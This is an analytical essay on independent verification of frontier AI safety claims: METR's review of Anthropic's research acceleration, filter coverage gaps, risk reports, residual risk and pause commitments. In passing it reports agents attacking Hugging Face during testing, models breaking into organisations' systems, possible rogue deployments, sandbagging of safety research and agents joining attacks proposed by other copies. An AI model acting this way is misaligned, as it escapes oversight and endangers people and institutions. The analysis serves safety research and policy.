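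METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks AI probably accounts for most of it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more credible.

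The estimate still doesn't establish whether AI itself has doubled the pace. The interval includes values below and above two, and "most of it" allows for other causes. If AI caused 60% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate. METR also calls its overall estimate highly uncertain and says it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

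In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported far larger gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure is hard to interpret, for the reasons METR gave when it criticised the February survey, but it needn't contradict the lower one. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, so research would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

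Anthropic left METR's main conclusions about risk in place but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For example, METR could say publicly that it had seen no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it could not publish its analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. A second expert might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, which is a good reason to have one review it.

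Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. This is a better reason than commercial secrecy alone, though here both would lead to the same redactions. Anthropic could resolve much of the checking problem by showing the full evidence to a second outside group or a government body under the same confidentiality rules.

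The public received a nearly complete account of METR's light review in October and a heavily redacted account of its deep investigation in November. The November account rests on far more evidence, but its reasoning is harder for readers to check.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than METR's formal review. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects that, given METR's findings, Anthropic could not be confident that it hadn't crossed the threshold. He acknowledges that the highest estimates are for Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but he considers the two reasonably close.

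The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Anthropic can defend its decision if a company must declare the threshold crossed only when the evidence shows that it probably has been, but METR's word "plausible" would be enough if the company must do so whenever it can't rule this out. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions, whereas a late alarm could come after the harm has begun. Anthropic had also revised this threshold since its February report, so a reviewer should apply both versions to the same evidence to see whether the rating depends on the revision.

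### A filter that did not cover everyone

A safeguard can work well where a company has installed it and still leave some of the company's models unprotected. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had run contractors' conversations with its models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, 133 million exchanges went unfiltered.

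These filters are classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and decide whether to stop it. Anthropic relied on them when it rated the risk in February, without knowing about the gap. In August it went back and raised that rating for known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after publication, notes that only this rating and the one for misalignment rose, and that neither went above "low".

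Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous requests but covers only 90% of M's traffic. It misses about 10.9% of dangerous requests overall. If engineers improve the filter until it catches 99.9%, the figure falls only to 10.1%, because nearly all the misses come from the uncovered traffic. A red team that attacked the public service, however skilled, would not discover the uncovered traffic, because the filter is switched on there.

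A verifier can check coverage fairly easily. Every exchange that passes through the filter should leave a record, so the verifier can compare the number of records with the number of exchanges the models handled. A difference of millions would be hard to miss. The verifier could also pick exchanges at random and look for the filter record of each one. By the rule of three, 300 exchanges would usually be enough to reveal a gap affecting 1% of the traffic.

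Both checks fail if the company's list of traffic omits the contractors, so the verifier should build the list from something the safety team doesn't control, such as the records of what ran on the chips. Anthropic could also have tested every known route each day with a harmless message that the filter should block, which would have given it more than 300 chances to notice the problem.

METR (2026) reported in June that outside testers had also found weaknesses in internal monitoring. A reviewer who reads "the company monitors its agents" in a safety case should therefore ask which agents it monitors, since when, and how anyone would know if the monitoring stopped.

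Anthropic reported the gap itself, and thezvi credits it for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident only after gathering transcripts for METR. A company has less reason to publish such a problem if the public treats every disclosure as proof that the company is worse than competitors that disclose nothing.

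### Building the argument from outside

A verifier can also build its own argument and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. METR did this in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It chose to examine the danger of rogue deployments, described earlier, and then gathered evidence from the companies.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and what it had learned from attacking one company's monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

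METR's main conclusion was that, in February and March, agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The assessment covers the models a company is using at a given time rather than a particular product, so it can include a model like M that never reaches the public.

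A verifier who builds a separate argument doesn't have to rely on the developer's list of threats. For example, a reviewer following Anthropic's eight claims considers each kind of misalignment in turn, whereas one using METR's approach asks what a group of agents would need to do next. If the two approaches give similar answers, a mistake in how either one divides the problem is less likely to matter. But both may use the same company data, so their agreement doesn't protect against errors in that data.

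METR left out some dangers, such as a model quietly weakening a company's safety research. That model would be doing authorised work on authorised computers, so it would not need a rogue deployment. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's report, likewise lists AI undermining human control indirectly as an excluded category. Anthropic's claim about diffuse sandbagging covers some of what METR left out, which is one reason to read a developer's case even when an outsider has written another.

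METR is unusually frank about the compromises it made. Any company could leave silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It needed a fairly strong reason to resist a redaction, and it sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer or regulator might have found especially useful. These compromises probably make the published evidence look somewhat better for the companies than what METR saw, but they don't suggest that METR's conclusions, which it stands by, are wrong.

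### Safety cases as a legal requirement

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training runs. Agents in training can already attack other systems, so the argument would be made while it could still prevent harm. It would also be harder to write, because there is no finished model to test before a run starts. The developer would have to rely on earlier models, forecasts of what training will produce, and the strength of the barriers around the run. Earlier models and forecasts could mislead because, as Anthropic has warned, capabilities may change suddenly with scale. A sensible requirement would make the developer update the case during training and state which results would lead it to stop the run.

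Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who must show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away whatever doesn't fit. This happened outside AI with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that many of those involved in preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the task as paperwork.

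The objection is strong against letting a developer write the case and then choose a friendly reader for it, but weaker against the safety case itself, because writing the argument down exposes it to people who want to find fault. METR could identify the blank survey answer and the missing branch about partial acceleration only because Anthropic had set out its evidence and reasoning. Without a written case, the company would still have believed the risk was very low, and outsiders would have had much less to criticise.

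To reduce the bias, the developer could pay a separate team to write the strongest case that M is dangerous, and give the reviewer both cases. It could also write down, before the tests, which results would lead it to stop calling the risk low. The reviewer could then compare the results with that list rather than with an explanation written afterwards.

Review has little effect if a developer whose case fails can carry on as before. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's current safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. After METR found the February evidence inadequate, Anthropic planned revisions to its report. If the law required an adequate case, a regulator could instead refuse to permit the training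 run until the developer had fixed the argument or changed its plans.

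## Risks that remain after every check is passed

Even if verifiers did every check on M well and reviewers found no serious fault in the developer's case, some risk would remain. Safety engineers call this residual risk and expect it in any industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as eliminating a risk or reducing it to an acceptable level, and says that organisations should decide at the planning stage what counts as acceptable. It also finds that advanced AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, so M could pass every check before anyone has agreed how much risk is too much.

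### An invented sum

Let the chance that M contributes to a catastrophe in a given year be 3%. Two percentage points of this come from kinds of problem that the checks cover, and one point comes from kinds they don't. Suppose that verifiers find 90% of the covered risk and the developer fixes what they find. The remaining risk is

2% × (1 − 0.9) + 1% = 0.2% + 1% = 1.2%.

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through flaws its tests look for, and a 1% chance through dangers they don't cover. If the tests catch 90% of the flaws, 0.2% of the first risk remains, and even perfect tests would leave the 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they help show where to put effort. Raising the 90% to 95% would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, and so would cutting the uncovered risk by a tenth. Once the tests are good, cutting the uncovered risk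 may well be cheaper. However, developers will tend to spend the money on improving the tests, because they can measure how many planted flaws the tests catch but not the danger from something nobody has thought of.

### Harm before the checks are complete

A model can do damage while verifiers are still testing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their capabilities. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing models before release was inadequate for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before the public has access to them.

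Verifiers may also have less time in future. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, while METR's investigation of research at the company took 11 weeks. If METR studied each new model that thoroughly, Anthropic could be using the next one before METR had finished. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that a model built with AI's help arrives sooner, which leaves even less time to check it before it helps build the one after. Written policies also allow some delay, during which an agent like M could write a great deal of code. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to update its risk report after it realises that an internal model requires this, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

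The developer can reduce this risk by giving M very little authority at first. M might start on a separate cluster with no internet access, with a person reviewing each code change, and gain permissions as it passes each check. This protects against problems that the tests would miss as well as those they would find. But the developer would lose weeks of work from its best model, and the protection depends on the isolation working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated.

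### Changes after the checks

New tools or fine-tuning can make a capability result out of date, as new tools did for GPT-4 Turbo. A company could repeat every check after every change, but its engineers may alter M's tools and instructions daily, so in practice it will exempt small changes.

The exemptions can add up. Suppose a rule exempts any update that raises the risk by less than 5%, and 20 updates in a row each raise it by just under that. The risk will then be about 2.7 times what it was (1.05²⁰), although no update required a new check. The company should compare each version with the last one that verifiers tested, not with the one before it. It could also tie M's permissions to the hash of its weights and an approved list of tools, so that M loses its account on the cluster if either changes without approval.

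Risk reports also go out of date as new models arrive. thezvi objects that Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months but releases models about every two months. Anthropic responds by updating the existing report with each release, which helps if the tests are still informative. According to the summary of Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. More frequent reports would not solve that problem.

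### Copies and developers outside the scheme

A thief who copies M's weights gets the model without the company's monitors, filters and logs. The evidence for claim 5, that the safeguards work, therefore doesn't apply to the stolen copy, and the thief can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Attackers also target verifiers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The main remedy is better security, including against insiders. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

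When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. thezvi thinks such a model presumably could not meet Anthropic's standard for chemical and biological weapons, which requires a strong argument that the model wouldn't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But open release lets researchers inspect a model without permission. Before releasing one, a developer should test the most dangerous version it can produce by fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Governments can also strengthen defences that don't depend on the model's behaviour, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders.

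Verifying M also does not reduce the risk from a rival developer that refuses to take part. Developers that expect to fail have the most reason to refuse, so a scheme that covers 90% of developers may cover much less than 90% of the risk. A government could make verification a condition of selling to public bodies or buying large numbers of chips. To cover developers abroad, it would need an agreement with other states and some way to monitor data centres there.

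### Harm from many agents together

Many tests examine one copy of a model at a time. Suppose only one copy of M in 10,000 would propose an attack unprompted, but any copy that reads such a proposal has a 90% chance of joining. A verifier who tests 100 copies separately has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer then runs 1,200 copies that can read one another's messages, there is about an 11% chance that at least one proposes an attack. If one does, more than 1,000 would probably join.

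The verifier would have missed M's readiness to follow other agents, which OpenAI's message-board test comes close to measuring. Verifiers should also test groups of agents as large as those the developer uses, because some behaviour may appear only when hundreds of them divide up the work.

Agents from different companies are harder to test together. If the purchasing agents of several hundred hospitals read a false report that a drug is running out, each might sensibly order extra, and together they could cause a real shortage. No agent would have exceeded its authority, and each company would have only a small part of the record. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by halting trading when prices move too fast. Limits on how quickly agents can buy, sell or send messages could likewise contain some accidents before anyone understands them.

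### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of the economy and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

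If AI did most of the work people do now, and did it better and more cheaply, people would lose much of their bargaining power. A strike achieves little against a firm with hardly any human workers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. These economic and political losses could reinforce each other. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let them replace more. The state could support people who had lost their wages, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes. They might remain comfortable and lose only their influence over events. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford what they need to survive.

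Suppose M's successors work at a bank, a ministry and a newspaper, and verifiers confirm all six claims about each of them. Those results would not rule out a gradual loss of control, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats as an unintended risk that no single agent or event causes. Much of the paper's remedy concerns how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs, which a test of one model doesn't address.

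The case for this risk rests more on incentives and historical comparisons than on measurement. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed steady through more than a century of automation, which is some reason to expect people to find new work again. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. It is still uncertain whether AI will do so cheaply enough, and how fast.

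Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that such scenarios include the pressures that make matters worse but leave out the ones that would slow this down, because they treat technology as the main force in history. People interpret what is happening and organise against it. Their expectations alone can change events, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and reversals, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives, and calls a sudden break of this kind a social singularity.

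He is probably right that a smooth decline without serious opposition is unlikely. But the opposition could still fail, because it requires leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's leverage will shrink. Together, the two accounts suggest that opposition would be most effective early, while firms and governments still need human workers.

To notice the problem in time, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Verifiers could audit these figures. Governments could also require that people, not AI, make critical decisions, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human work. But countries that limited AI's influence in these ways might fall behind countries that didn't, so Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. They say nobody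 has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A faithful model and an unlawful order

M could also help cause a catastrophe by obeying. Suppose the head of M's developer, or of a government that has taken control of the company, wants to seize power illegally and orders M to watch his opponents, write propaganda and break into the election authority's computers. His signature on the delegation is valid, M has no aims of its own, and the people who run the safeguards answer to him. This could happen a week after a verifier confirmed every claim about M's capabilities and alignment.

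Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that members of the security forces can refuse orders, and that automating those forces would weaken this check on the state. Nobody has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, so the weakening is a forecast, but better alignment doesn't make it less likely. If alignment means only that M does what its operator wants, a better aligned M would be more useful to the plotter.

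Verifiers could test whether M refuses clearly unlawful orders, including orders that seem to come from the chief executive. The company could require several people to approve any change to M's instructions, and send copies of the logs to an outsider whom the executive can't dismiss. But a model that overrides its developers whenever it classifies their actions as wrong would be hard to correct if it classified them badly, and during a struggle for power people often disagree about which orders are lawful.

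### When nobody acts on a true finding

Sometimes verifiers find a real problem and the developer doesn't fix it. The invented calculation used a single figure, 90%, for finding and fixing combined. Suppose instead that verifiers find 95% of the covered risk but the developer fixes only 60% of what they find. That removes 57% of the covered risk and leaves a total risk of 1.86%. If verifiers found all of the covered risk, the total would still be 1.8% unless the developer also fixed a larger share of it.

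Competition can make a developer reluctant to act. Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The company still says it will hold back if it is in the lead and will try to at least match competitors' strong safety measures. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do.

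thezvi replies that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough is at stake. He also worries that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause, so that it might be unable to pause even if it wanted to. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic disagrees. He thinks the new policy effectively preserves the aims of the old one, which included pressing the company to reduce risks and trying out practices that others could adopt.

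Anthropic's argument is sound if its safeguards are better than its rivals' and nobody else would pause if it did. But every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop. A promise to pause when the others pause would avoid the problem, provided each company could check on the rest. A coordinated slowdown has some support. When Dario Amodei called for a voluntary one in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, though The Indian Express notes that President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, did not.

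A company can also fail to act because it has moved a threshold or reads it narrowly. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating research. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR, but took no part in its investigation and had not seen the unredacted report when she reached that conclusion.

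According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guesses are that the pace has doubled and that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the threshold refers to the total pace, those guesses put Anthropic at it. If AI's contribution alone has to double the pace, the figure is about 1.8, just short of the 2 required. The conditions as Cotra gives them support using the total. The choice matters because Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

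Companies remove some thresholds entirely. thezvi reports that the February policy stopped checking for dangerous capabilities in cyber operations. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems that same year, and the policy no longer had a cyber threshold for judging the incidents. Companies need to correct badly designed thresholds, but an independent body could approve each change and apply it only to models trained afterwards.

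Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would place outside evaluators inside leading AI companies. The article lists whether to require fixes when models fail as an open question for the next Congress. Without a deadline for repairs and a regulator that can suspend a model, evaluators will mostly have to rely on publicity to get companies to fix their models.

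### False confidence or useful pressure?

Verification could make things worse if a good report led people to take more risks. In the original calculation, checking M reduces the risk from 3% to 1.2%. If the developer responded by using M more than 2.5 times as widely, and the risk grew in proportion, the total risk would be higher than if nobody had checked M.

Developers have commercial reasons to want a favourable report. ETV Bharat reports that METR studied Anthropic's research while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of capture, in which companies gain influence over the people who check them, and of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals. A captured verifier would reassure people without reducing risk. According to Broadband Breakfast, the paper also says that the industry's proposals mostly concern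 catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. A favourable report could therefore also distract from problems that people already have.

However, even weak checks can deter carelessness if the penalty for being caught is large enough. Suppose leaving out a safeguard would save a company $2 million, verifiers have only a 5% chance of noticing, and being caught would cost $50 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the company does better to install the safeguard. It would have no such incentive if being caught cost it nothing, even if the check were perfect.

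Verification also makes agreements to slow down more credible, since a company is unlikely to keep to one if it suspects its rivals are cheating. A slowdown would give researchers time to improve their tests and the public time to decide what it will accept. Even without a slowdown, outsiders need some source of information about AI development. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argues, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that they struggle to tell how fast AI is advancing because most research takes place inside the companies.

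The published reviews have not all been reassuring, which suggests that evaluators do more than provide comfort. In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July, and reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to 80,000 Hours, the second finding persuaded some experts that recursive self-improvement was closer than they had thought. But Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 within days of the November report, so there is better evidence that verification informs people than that it restrains companies.

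Verification still seems more likely to reduce risk than to increase it, mainly because developers were already putting new models to work quickly before outsiders checked them. A favorable report probably wouldn't persuade such a developer to use M two and a half times as much, but it could have more influence on a hospital or an army that would otherwise have waited. A report for hospitals or armies should give the date after which they should stop relying on it and list the risks that nobody checked.
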